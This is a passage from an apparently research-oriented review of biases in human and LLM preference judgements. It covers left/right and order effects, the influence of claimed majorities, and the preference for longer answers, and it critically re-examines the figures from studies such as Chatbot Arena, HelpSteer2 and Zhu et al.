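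### The left-hand page at Microsoft

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, uses paid judges to compare versions of its results. A judge sees two pages of results for the same query side by side and says which is better. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) looked for a left-side bias in these judgements. They collected ten labels for each of about 5,000 pairs of pages, five with one page on the left and five with the other. Any difference in quality therefore cancels out, so the main doubt about HelpSteer2 does not apply here.

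Among experienced judges, appearing on the left increased preference for a page by about 2% (p = 0.03). This seems to be a relative figure. With 50,000 labels, the chi-squared value of 4.92 that Thomas and colleagues report corresponds to a split of about 50.5% to 49.5%. The left-hand page therefore wins 2% more often than the right-hand one, a difference of one percentage point.

The second experiment used 1,000 untrained judges and a single pair of pages. The pages had the same content, but one had the usual white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of judges preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. The left position therefore raised preference for the plainly worse page by 11 percentage points, a relative increase of 51%.

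One judge in nine always clicking on the left would be enough to produce that gap. Judges who clicked at random would add equally to the green page's share on both sides, and may explain part of the 21% who chose it when it was on the right. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the judges' experience. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different pages.

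A one-point bias hardly matters when one page is much better than the other, but a search company testing small changes to its rankings may be looking for an improvement no larger than the bias. Thomas and colleagues recommend showing each system on the left and on the right equally often. This removes the bias from the average but not from individual labels.

### Fast choices in a code editor, and a missing figure for Chatbot Arena

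Programmers had the largest order effect of any human group. LMArena's *Copilot Arena*, a code editor add-on, showed them two suggested completions, one above the other, and recorded which one they accepted. The top completion accounted for 82% of acceptances, 64 percentage points more than the bottom one.

The completions differed in keystroke as well as position. Users pressed Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one (*Copilot Arena*, 2025). Many code editors also use Tab to accept suggestions, so some users will have pressed it out of habit. But the median user took seven seconds to choose, which Arena (formerly LMArena) takes as a sign that people read the completions.

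The results for individual models suggest that many users read the top completion and accepted it without reading the other if it was good enough. Users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completions 86.7% of the time when they were on top, and Gemini Flash's 85% of the time. At the bottom, where accepting a completion took an extra key, the rates were 23.4% and 12.8%, so the stronger model's advantage was clear only there. If the platform had always put the same model on top, its data would have shown very little about which was better.

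Chatbot Arena, which LMArena also runs, would be a better place to look, because voting for the left or the right answer takes the same effort. The published votes record which model was A and which was B. With 30,000 votes, the standard error of the net difference would be about 0.6 points, small enough to detect a lean of two points. However, there seems to be no published left/right win rate. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) merged LMArena votes with two other collections of human preferences and assigned the labels A and B at random. An even split between A and B in their data therefore can't show whether voters favoured one side of the screen.

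### Chewing gum and salespeople

Psychologists and market researchers studied order effects in paired choices long before chatbots existed. In a paired product test, someone tries two products in turn and says which they prefer. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, from the market research firm Ipsos, cites a 1969 paper by Day for order effects in such tests but doesn't give their size or direction. It also cites 1951 figures from Payne for lists of survey answers, in which an option near the top gained six points on average compared with one near the middle, and an option near the bottom gained two. Because both ends of a list can benefit, lists are a poor guide to what happens with two items.

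*First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) separated order in time from position in space. An experimenter approached 207 adults sitting alone at a Boston train station and put two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one just after the other. The experiment varied which brand came first and which side it lay on. Among people who had to choose within about a second, 62% took the piece that had appeared first, compared with 51% of those who chose after thinking about it. On the scale used here, the effect is 24 points for the snap choices and 2 for the considered ones.

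Carney and Banaji conclude that people prefer whatever comes first when they choose automatically, and that deliberation can override this. The gum data support the first claim better than the second. The snap choices (62%) differ significantly from an even split and the considered ones (51%) don't, but the 11-point difference between them is only about 1.6 standard errors, so with so few people it could be chance.

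Their other experiments give the idea more support. In one, 123 people saw photographs of two salespeople, and of other pairs, for 30 seconds each. A computer test then timed how quickly they linked each name with "better" or "worse". They linked the one they had seen first with "better" more readily. But when Carney and Banaji asked them outright which they preferred, order had no significant effect (p = 0.78). An experiment in which 31 participants saw photographs of two convicts also found an effect in the timed test but no significant effect on stated preference. An annotator's verdict is a stated preference, so these null results are more relevant to annotation than the effects in the timed tests.

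### How often people contradict themselves

None of these experiments shows how many verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. The best evidence on that comes from conjoint survey experiments in political science, in which respondents choose between two invented options, such as candidates or housing developments, described feature by feature in a table. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight such published studies with 3,289 respondents. Each respondent made five choices and then, a few moments later, saw the first pair again with left and right swapped.

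In this swap test, respondents picked the same option in both orders in 77% of cases, with agreement ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies. These figures exclude people who failed an attention check, so they roughly describe how fairly careful respondents behave.

Clayton and colleagues turn self-agreement into an error rate. Suppose that everyone has a preference and that each answer misstates it with probability τ, independently on the two occasions. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

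agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

With 77% agreement, τ is about 0.13. The 2023 crowd workers kept their verdict in 62% of pairs, which gives a τ of about 0.26 by the same formula. If the assumptions hold for them, about one in four of their verdicts differed from what they would have said on reflection.

The error rate includes any effect of order, because every repeated pair had its sides exchanged. In three further surveys, respondents were randomly shown the repeated pair either with its sides exchanged or as before. They agreed with themselves about 84% of the time after an exchange and about 87% of the time without one. The excess for people, which could not be calculated from the 2023 study, is therefore 0.87 − 0.84, or about 0.03. Roughly five in six of the choices that changed after an exchange would have changed without one.

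The ratio fits the crowd workers' evenly divided flips, but it comes from tables of features rather than chatbot answers and may be different for long texts.

Memory also seems to matter less than one might fear. None of the 9,472 respondents across Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing a repeated question, even when asked to explain how they had chosen. They saw only a few other tables between the question and its repeat, but the tables looked much alike. Crowd workers who read 30 pairs of answers to one question had more chance to recognise a sentence.

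Some of the inconsistency comes from the difficulty of weighing several features at once. Clayton and colleagues also asked people to choose between two candidates and to answer simple questions about party and policy, then repeated both tasks a week later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time for the candidates and between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time for the simple questions.

Judging one item at a time doesn't remove the problem. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained judges who saw a near-copy of a document they had already labelled gave it a different label 15% to 24% of the time. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of cases. One annotator gave the same exchange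 of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and a swap test probably couldn't reveal a preference in that case.

### What decides the direction

The table puts the results on one scale. A positive number means people favoured the option shown first, on the left or on top.

| Who chose | How they met the pair | Net difference, in points | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2023 | One after the other | +2 | Within chance |
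| HelpSteer2 annotators (Wang and colleagues) | As Response 1 and Response 2 | −5 | Stronger models may have written Response 2 |
| Experienced search judges (Thomas and colleagues) | Side by side | +1 | Only just significant |
| Untrained search judges (Thomas and colleagues) | Side by side | +11 | A single pair of pages |
| Gum takers, snap choice (Carney and Banaji) | One after the other | +24 | 113 people |
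| Gum takers, after thought (Carney and Banaji) | One after the other | +2 | Within chance |
| Programmers (LMArena) | One above the other | +64 | The top option took one key |

When search results were shown side by side, people favoured whichever side they looked at first. When pieces of gum were shown in sequence, people took the first piece if rushed and showed no clear preference otherwise. The gum result doesn't support what one might expect of sequential presentation, that it favours the last item because it is freshest in memory.

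A study of debates also seems to contradict it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. When the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% judged correctly, compared with 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

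Carney and Banaji suggest that the first item may become the standard against which people measure the next, and that people tend to prefer the standard. They also note that people who have to consider every option fully tend to choose the most recent one. The HelpSteer2 annotators had to consider both responses fully, because they rated each one before comparing them. If their lean toward the second response was a real order effect, this would explain its direction.

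How close two options are in quality affects the size of the position bias more than its direction. When the options are nearly equal, even a slight bias can decide the choice. Consistent with this, most of the gap in HelpSteer2 is among slight preferences. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4, whose position bias almost disappeared when one of the two models it was comparing was much better. The green page is an exception, but judges who don't look at the pages won't notice that one is unreadable.

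Similarity in features is a poor guide to how close two options are in appeal, because a voter can like two candidates equally even if they differ on every feature in the table. Clayton and colleagues expected people to contradict themselves more when the two profiles had similar features, but found no systematic sign of it.

Effort explains more of the differences in size. The leans of more than ten points all come from people who were hurrying, were untrained or could save a keystroke. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) found a related pattern in lists of answers, where people favoured the earlier ones, and more strongly when they had more answers to get through. Someone who wants to finish quickly can take the first acceptable option and skip the rest, which always favours the earlier option. Annotators who have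 to rate both answers and justify their choice can't easily take this shortcut, so any lean they still have could favour either position.

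## What people choose when told what others prefer

The crowd workers of 2023 followed an invented majority far more often than the order of the answers. Older experiments on Mechanical Turk found similar effects with pictures, news stories and hotels. In those that used pairs, an item gained 10 to 35 percentage points when a claim of popularity was moved to it from its rival. Among careful judges, an item gained about five points at most from its position. It is harder to say whether the people who followed the majority made a mistake, because a real majority is often worth following and few of them could have known that the one they saw was invented.

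### Second thoughts about babies and loveseats

Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011), in *To Switch or Not To Switch*, asked workers to compare pairs of pictures, then to compare some of the same pairs again after seeing how many other people had supposedly preferred each picture. Some workers chose which of two babies looked cuter on a product label, and others chose which of two loveseats (small sofas) they would suggest to a friend. The results were similar for both kinds of picture.

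Each participant made 23 or 24 comparisons, in which four test pairs appeared twice. The second time, the screen showed a majority against the participant's first choice, in a ratio of about 2:1, 5:1, 10:1 or 20:1. The counts were invented and totalled 150 to 200 people, so a participant might read that 103 people disagreed and 51 agreed, or that 181 disagreed and 9 agreed. Other pairs were filler, with counts that were evenly split or favoured the participant's choice.

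One group saw the counts immediately after choosing. Another saw them 11.5 pairs later on average, with the left and right pictures swapped. A control group had the same delay and swap but saw no counts.

| When the pair came back | Counts shown | Participants | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Yes | 147 | 14.1% |
| About 11.5 pairs later | Yes | 190 | 32.5% |
| About 11.5 pairs later | No | 96 | 10.1% |

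Zhu and colleagues subtract the control group's reversal rate of 10.1% from the 32.5% among people told what others preferred, and attribute the remaining 22.4 points to social influence. This is close to the excess that the 2023 study could not provide for people. Because the control group also saw the pictures with their positions swapped, the subtraction removes any effect of position along with ordinary indecision. The crowd always backed the rejected picture, so it could only add reversals. It overturned about a quarter of the 90% of choices that would otherwise have stood.

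The abstract compares this 22.4% with 14.1% for the group that answered at once, but the 14.1% is a raw rate with no control of its own. The delayed group's raw rate is 32.5%. Subtracting some reversals from the 14.1% would widen the gap, so the conclusion that influence was stronger after a delay still holds.

The screening of participants is a bigger worry. To catch people who clicked without looking, Zhu and colleagues showed one pair twice in a row with the sides exchanged, and dropped anyone whose choice changed. Based on the planned group sizes, about 61% of the immediate group remained, compared with 79% of the delayed group. The screening therefore removed more people from the immediate group for changing their choice between consecutive screens, which is very close to what the experiment was measuring in that group.

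Reversals became more common as the majority grew, but then less common, and a 20:1 majority was no more effective than a 5:1 or 10:1 majority. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may resist when they feel pushed, or may want their own vote to count. If X₁ people agree with a participant, X₂ disagree and N is their total, then a vote for the minority moves the average by X₂/(N(N + 1)) and a vote for the majority moves it by X₁/(N(N + 1)). Against a 20:1 majority, sticking to one's choice has 20 times as much influence as giving in. But with 181 against 9 it still moves the average by only half a percentage point, which seems a weak reason to stick to a choice between loveseats. Participants may not have believed that 181 out of 190 people agreed about which baby was cuter.

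A near-unanimous crowd can be very persuasive on questions that have a right answer. In *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), people answered a two-way question and could change their answer after seeing how computer-controlled participants had answered. When most of those participants disagreed with them, 30% of people switched, compared with 7% when the participants were evenly split and 4% when most agreed. When nine out of ten disagreed, more than half switched.

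Participants were also more likely to reverse a first choice they had made slowly, with the odds about 1.4 times as high for each additional standard deviation of decision time. Zhu and colleagues interpret long decisions as a sign that the two pictures were nearly equal in appeal. Order effects also tend to be largest when the two options are closely matched.

### Why a reversal rate is not a bias proportion

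In the 2023 test, Koo and colleagues found that workers followed the note's majority both times in 47% of pairs. This figure can't be compared directly with a reversal rate of 22.4% or 14.1%. A reversal overturns an earlier choice, which people may defend, but workers in the 2023 study had made no choice when they first saw a pair and its note. The chance rates also differ. A person who ignores the crowd and chooses at random reverses half of their choices but follows a moving majority both times in a quarter of pairs.

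Both can be put on one scale, with some assumptions, by measuring how much more likely people are to choose an item when the crowd backs it than when the crowd backs its rival. Participants in the delayed group kept their first choice in 67.5% of cases when the crowd opposed it. If the crowd had supported it, they would presumably have kept it at least as often as the control group did, which was 89.9% of the time. The maximum is 100%, so the gain is between 22 and 33 percentage points.

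For the 2023 workers, the gain is the share of pairs in which they followed the note both times, minus the share in which they went against it both times. Koo and colleagues don't report the second share. If it was 0.19, the rate expected from indecision alone, the gain is 28 points. On these rough assumptions, the two experiments give fairly similar results.

In two other experiments, people were told which option was more popular before they chose, so they had no earlier choice to defend. In *2377 People Like this Article*, Sakamoto, Ma and Nickerson showed 78 workers two stories from Digg, a website where readers voted for news. The workers were told that 2,377 people liked one story and 827 liked the other, although the second was actually more popular. Of the workers, 63% chose the story with the higher false count. Sakamoto and colleagues compare this with 26%, the story's real share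 of the votes, but that is a poor baseline because their first experiment found no sign that stories with more Digg votes interested readers more. The result is a little over two standard errors above an even split. The higher count was always shown with the same story, so some workers may have chosen that story because it was better.

Their test with ratings avoids this problem. Half of 98 workers read that earlier readers had given a story 2 out of 5, and the other half read that the same story had received 4. Workers rated stories 3.16 on average when they saw the low figure and 3.54 when they saw the high one.

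In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked nearly 1,200 workers to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. The answers were random numbers in random order, one above the other. Workers chose the top answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% of the time when it was labeled the most popular, a difference of 7 percentage points. If the label would have helped the bottom answer just as much, moving it from the bottom answer to the top would raise the top answer's share by 14 points.

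Abbassi, Aperjis and Huberman (2011), in *Swayed by Friends or by the Crowd?*, set two kinds of popularity against each other. Workers imagined that they were about to book a hotel and were indifferent between two. One hotel had more stars from the general public, and the other had more recommendations from friends. Abbassi and colleagues collected 350 valid responses and fitted the model

log odds of choosing hotel 1 = 0.735 × (difference in stars) + 0.205 × (difference in friends).

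One extra star roughly doubles the odds that an option is chosen, raising an even chance to 68%. One extra friend raises it to 55%, and it takes four extra friends to outweigh one extra star.

In another study, which used film trailers instead of hotels, an extra star multiplied the odds by only 1.4. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that people choose more randomly when less is at stake. They also conclude that friends' negative opinions influence choices more than positive ones, because removing one negative opinion multiplied the odds by 1.32, while adding a positive one multiplied them by 1.22. That difference is only suggestive, because it is just under two standard errors and comes from separate groups of workers.

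| Experiment | Cue | Gain when the cue changes sides, in points | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | A note giving 85% | About 28 | Workers opposed the note both times in 19% of pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues, after a delay | Majorities from 2:1 to 20:1 | 22 to 33 | Support never makes people drop a choice |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | 2,377 likes against 827 | 26 | The stories were equally appealing |
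| Burghardt and colleagues | A "most popular" label | 14 | The label works equally well on either answer |
| Abbassi and colleagues, hotels | One extra star | 35 | The hotels are otherwise equal |
| Abbassi and colleagues, hotels | One extra friend | 10 | The hotels are otherwise equal |

The hotel figures show how much weight people give to popularity when they have no other information. Workers who had read two answers or looked at two pictures also had their own opinion to compare with the majority's.

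### Popularity against position

Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, compared the effects of popularity and position in a long list rather than in pairs. Workers scrolled through 100 science stories and recommended the ones they thought reported important topics. Some saw a true count of earlier participants' votes beside each story.

Popular stories may simply be better, so Hogg and Lerman first estimated how people would vote without the vote counts. They used data from workers who saw the stories in random order to estimate how likely someone is to look at a story in a given position, and how likely someone who looks at it is to vote for it. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the expected chance of a vote. They then divided the range of vote counts into four bands. Stories in the top band received about twice as many votes, relative to the number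 expected, as stories in the bottom band. The equivalent ratio was three for content and four for position, and Hogg and Lerman conclude that popularity mattered about half as much as either.

The estimate for very popular stories is uncertain because only 165 of about 81,000 story showings fell into the top band. The model also assumed that stories were fairly similar in appeal, so votes that a very good story received because of its quality could look like an effect of its popularity.

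Position matters so much in this experiment because few people read to the middle of a list of 100, where a story gets about a fifth as much attention as the top one. In a pair, both items are easy to see. That probably explains why position outweighs popularity here, while the reverse is true in the pairwise experiments.

Vote counts also made people more likely to recommend the stories they opened to read in full. They recommended 66% of these stories with counts and half without, and the increase held when Hogg and Lerman compared the same stories both ways. So the counts changed people's opinions as well as drawing their attention. Workers who saw counts also spent less effort, finishing about 20% sooner. Those who opened any stories opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 without counts.

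The effects of position and popularity are hard to separate when the popular item always comes first. In their 2018 experiment with answers from a forum for English learners, Burghardt and colleagues invented a score for each answer and put the highest at the top. Workers choosing between two answers slightly favoured the bottom one when there were no scores, but 58% chose the top one when scores were shown. Once they controlled for position, Burghardt and colleagues found that the score had a negligible effect. Because the higher score was always on top, this mainly rules out an effect of the score's size.

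Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, found no evidence that a song's popularity affected whether people bought it. They gave 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, enough money to buy two songs out of ten, and participants spent 17 minutes on average listening and deciding. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations made no significant difference to any song's share of purchases, but a song in the first slot on the screen gained up to 5% more downloads than songs elsewhere.

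Antenore and colleagues describe the social influence as "essentially zero", but their test could have missed a fairly large effect. They compared each song separately and required p < 0.005. With about 390 purchases in the control group and 320 in the group that saw download counts, a song with a 10% share would have had to gain or lose more than six percentage points to count as affected. The experiment is still useful as contrary evidence, because its participants were choosing for themselves and had plenty of time.

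### Copied labels and the rankings built on them

A popularity cue can also lower the quality of crowd workers' data. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked workers whether a document was relevant to a search topic. Workers judged one document at a time rather than comparing pairs, so the results can't be placed on the scale above. When shown only the topic and the document, they agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time.

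To test the bandwagon effect, Eickhoff showed workers invented counts of how many of ten earlier workers had chosen each label. Workers called a document relevant more often when the count for "relevant" was higher, whether or not the document was relevant. Counts of four to six had little effect, and large majorities for "not relevant" had a somewhat weaker effect than large majorities for "relevant".

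Accuracy also fell, from 80% to 76%, when Eickhoff showed workers the true counts of their predecessors' votes, apparently because later workers copied early mistakes. In a larger experiment, with 4,500 pairs of topic and document, accuracy was 69% with true counts and 79% without. The loss ranged from one point on two sets of medical articles to 22 points on one set of news reports.

People collect such labels to rank search engines, so Eickhoff ranked the entries in eight past competitions with them and compared the results with rankings based on expert labels. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for labels from the plain task and 0.74 for labels from workers who had seen the earlier votes. Seeing the votes made no difference in one competition and lowered the correlation by 0.21 in the two worst cases.

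Copying also defeats the usual remedy for careless labels, which is to ask several workers and take the majority. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If the second and third copy the first, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single worker.

### Is following the majority a mistake?

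Following other people's judgements is often reasonable for the person choosing. Suppose one of Eickhoff's workers thinks a document is irrelevant, but two earlier workers independently called it relevant. If each of the three is right 80% of the time, and half of all documents are relevant, each earlier vote multiplies the odds of relevance by 4 and the worker's own opinion divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the document is relevant, so the worker should call it relevant too.

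A majority deserves more weight when it is large, competent and well-meaning, and when its members decided independently. *Majority rules*, a review by Mercier and Morin (2019), finds that participants usually give too much weight to their own opinion compared with the majority's. By that standard, the workers who ignored a majority may have made the bigger mistake.

Eickhoff's result with true votes conflicts with Mercier and Morin's conclusion. An ideal judge can't become less accurate on average by learning something true, because they can always disregard it. Workers who saw true votes became less accurate, so they must have used them badly. Their pay of three cents a label may help explain the difference. A worker paid at that rate can save time by copying a vote without reading the document, and then has no opinion of their own to weigh against it.

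For anyone who collects verdicts, the harm depends on whether the majority is real. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, model a series of people who each see the average of all earlier ratings. If p is the share of people who would like an item without any influence, the chance that the nth rating is positive is

λₙ p + (1 − λₙ) × (average of the earlier ratings),

where λₙ is the weight that people give to their own taste. The first person sees no ratings, so the expected value of the first rating is p. The second person mixes p with something whose expected value is p, which again gives p, and so on for everyone after that. Ratings are therefore correct on average, and in this sense Knyazev and Oosterhuis deny that the bandwagon effect is a bias.

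But they also prove that the average may never settle on p, however many people rate the item. In the extreme case where everyone copies the first person, an item that 60% of people would like has a 60% chance of a perfect score and a 40% chance of a score of zero. Its expected score is the correct 60%, but its actual score is never 60%.

When people are shown an invented majority, even the average rating is wrong. Replacing the earlier ratings in the formula with a constant 0.85 gives an expected rating of λp + (1 − λ) × 0.85. If half of people like an item (p = 0.5) and they give their own taste a weight of λ = 0.8, the expected rating is 0.57 instead of 0.5. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because each has the same expected error.

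A real majority that favours the worse option can correct itself. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* reanalyses experiments in which popularity at first heavily favoured the worse option, and finds that the better option gained ground in each. But in simulations by Burghardt and colleagues, when a website lists the most popular answer first, the better of two answers is sure to reach the top only if it is better by a large enough margin.

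Both sides of this argument assume that workers take the figure as a fact about other people, but workers may read it as a hint from the requester, who posted the task and wrote the note. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and the worker then loses the payment and some of their approval rating. A worker who wonders why the screen mentions a majority could reasonably conclude that the requester wants the majority's answer.

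Some requesters treat agreement with a crowd as a sign of good work. Abbassi and colleagues included a test question in which one option had a single star and ten negative opinions from friends, and the other had more stars and ten recommendations. They rejected anyone who chose the first option. This is a sensible way to catch random clicking, but it also removes people who ignore popularity. In the 2023 study, only workers with an approval rate above 97% could take part, so all of them had a long record of satisfying requesters.

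### Experiments that could separate the reasons

Zhu and colleagues distinguish between following others to be right and following them to be accepted, and note that the two are hard to separate. People may also follow others' preferences because they take them as a hint from the requester. People would react differently to small changes in the task depending on which of these three motives they had.

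| Change to the task | Wants to be right | Wants to be accepted | Wants to please the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority is larger | Follows more | Follows more | Little change |
| The majority never read the answers | Stops following | May still follow | Still follows |
| Other workers can see the choice | No change | Follows more | No change |
| Payment is guaranteed whatever the answer | No change | No change | Follows less |

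Majority size is the only factor that has been tested much, and the results conflict. Larger majorities were more persuasive in Eickhoff's relevance task and in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, which fits the explanation that people want to be right or accepted. But the size of the score hardly mattered in the 2018 experiment on forum answers, and the largest majority was not the most effective when people chose between babies or loveseats. These results better fit the explanation that people treat others' preferences as a hint. Mercier and Morin also describe the evidence on size as mixed.

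Zhu and colleagues propose the test in the third row because participants may have assumed that later visitors would see their votes. In an anonymous task, workers probably care little about being accepted by other workers, though they could still agree with others out of habit.

Participants in the song experiment had the least reason to please the requester, since they kept what they bought. But the experiment also differed from the Mechanical Turk studies in the time people took, the money they had and the number of options, so it can't show which difference mattered. Antenore and colleagues suggest repeating it with free songs, which would isolate the effect of money.

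The simplest design for pairwise judgements would keep the screen of the 2023 study and change only the note. One group would read that 85% of people who had compared the answers preferred System A. Another would read that a computer had picked the figure of 85% at random. Because a random figure is not evidence of quality or of anyone's opinion, any effect in that group would have to come from the requester's apparent wishes or from the mere mention of System A. Guaranteeing payment to half of each group would help distinguish these two causes.

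## Whether people favour the longer or more prominent answer

In large collections of votes from chatbot users, people choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter. It is unclear how much of this is a bias, because longer answers often contain more and nobody has fully separated length from content. Visual salience, meaning how much something catches the eye, strongly affects hurried choices between snacks. But no experiment seems to have made one of two AI answers brighter or bigger on the screen while changing nothing else.

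### Two things called salience

Advanced Hindsight's *Salience*, a short reference entry, defines something as salient in psychology if it "noticeably stands out". Salience depends on contrast with the surroundings. A dark food packet on a shelf of bright ones is therefore as salient as a bright packet among dark ones, though standing out does not make the food in either packet any better.

Koo and colleagues used "salience" only to mean length, which they counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long answer can be more prominent because it fills more of the screen and holds the reader's attention for longer, but a one-line reply next to a full page may stand out more.

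Choosing an answer by its length may not be a mistake, unlike choosing by brightness. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, contrast length with gender and race, which a fair decision should ignore. A fair judge of answers should take length into account, because the extra words may be useful.

### What a rate of 52% can hide

The crowd workers of 2023 chose the longer answer 52% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected if length had no effect, but judges of very different quality can produce the same rate. Suppose that in 50 of 100 pairs the longer answer adds something useful, and in the other 50 it only repeats itself. A careful judge might pick the longer answer in 45 of the useful pairs and 7 of the repetitive ones, a total of 52. A judge who ignores the content might pick it in 26 of each, and a judge who finds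 useful detail tiring and mistakes repetition for thoroughness might pick it in 10 useful pairs and 42 repetitive ones. Both would also pick it 52 times, but the three judges would choose the better answer in 88, 50 and 18 pairs respectively.

In the same study, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 56% of the time overall, but 71% of the time when large models wrote the answers and 46% when small models did. ChatGPT's corresponding rates were 84% and 56%. One possible reason is that large models usually use the extra words to add information, while small ones are more likely to ramble.

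Koo and colleagues call these differences small and doubt that quality explains the preference for length. They note that all the models' answers scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer. But BERTScore puts GPT-4 almost level with 7-billion-parameter models, so it is probably too coarse to detect the differences a judge notices. Koo and colleagues give no such split for the crowd workers, so we can't tell whether one underlies the 52% too.

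### People and models on the same pairs

Saito and colleagues first tested GPT-4 alone. They had Vicuna 7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of these answers in both orders, and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a draw. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The preference grew faster with length for some prompts than for others, so no single correction would fit all three.

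GPT-4 may have been right, since Vicuna's longer posts could have been better. Saito and colleagues therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of conversations with an AI assistant. People tended to favour the longer conversation here too. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them when they had picked the longer one, but much less often when they had picked the shorter one. Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias as the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

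verbosity bias = P(model disagrees, given that the person chose the shorter) − P(model disagrees, given that the person chose the longer).

The verbosity bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do, but the formula alone can't establish that. Suppose that a person and a model each choose the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs, and that they disagree on 34. Because their totals are equal, the disagreements must split evenly. The model therefore disagrees with the person on 17 of the 30 pairs where the person chose the shorter answer (56.7%), and on 17 of the 70 where the person chose the longer one (24.3%). The verbosity bias is the difference between these rates, 0.324, which is almost the same as GPT-4's, even though the model favours longer answers no more than the person does.

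The formula gives a positive number whenever two judges both favour long answers and sometimes disagree for other reasons. A second human judge would probably score above zero too, and that score would be the right baseline for GPT-4. HH-RLHF has only one human verdict per pair, so it can't provide this baseline. Even the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may partly reflect how often each disagreed with people overall.

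Other comparisons suggest that people and models share the preference, but do not clearly show which has it more strongly. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses language models to simulate human feedback, compared its simulated annotators with 13 crowd workers and found that both favoured longer answers and answers with lists. Only the simulated annotators favoured the answer that came first. This fits the other 2023 study, in which people and models differed far more on order than on length.

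Models may prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that listen to speech, using a spoken version of Chatbot Arena's data. In pairs with tied ratings, every model leaned towards the longer answer. Length presumably influences the models more than it influenced the raters who called those pairs ties. But some of those raters may have slightly preferred the longer answer and had no way to record it.

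*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) gives a more indirect hint that people favour length less than a model judge does. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. The revised version estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. Its developers fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features, then set the length difference to zero and predict the choices again. This raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. If the judge had liked length exactly as much as the voters did, removing its preference should have moved the two rankings apart. However, the comparison is between whole rankings, and the voters and the judge assessed answers to different questions.

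### Estimating the effect of length from votes

Chatbot Arena's own correction for length, called style control, works on the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site at the time, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that the left answer wins = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_left − θ_right + γz)).

As before, θ is the strength of each model. The new variable z measures how much longer the left answer is, and γ is the weight that voters give to this difference. LMSYS uses the relative difference, (length_left − length_right)/(length_left + length_right), because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalises it so that its coefficient is comparable with those for headers, lists and bold type, which have their own terms.

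Because each model has its own strength term, a model that always writes long answers and always wins doesn't raise γ. The estimate depends mainly on what happens within a match-up, such as whether model A beats model B more often on questions where A's answer is unusually long.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) reports new coefficients from a regression that adds emojis and emotional tone. These appear to be the latest coefficients available in numerical form.

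| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Coefficient, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time. An answer is therefore about 12 percentage points more likely to win when it is longer by that amount than when it is shorter by the same amount. This effect is larger than careful annotators' preference for a position, and near the low end of the gains from claims of popularity. The same calculation for bold type gives a difference of less than one percentage point.

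These coefficients understate how much formatting matters, because long answers tend to contain more of it. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Leaving out formatting instead raised the coefficient for length only from 0.249 to 0.267.

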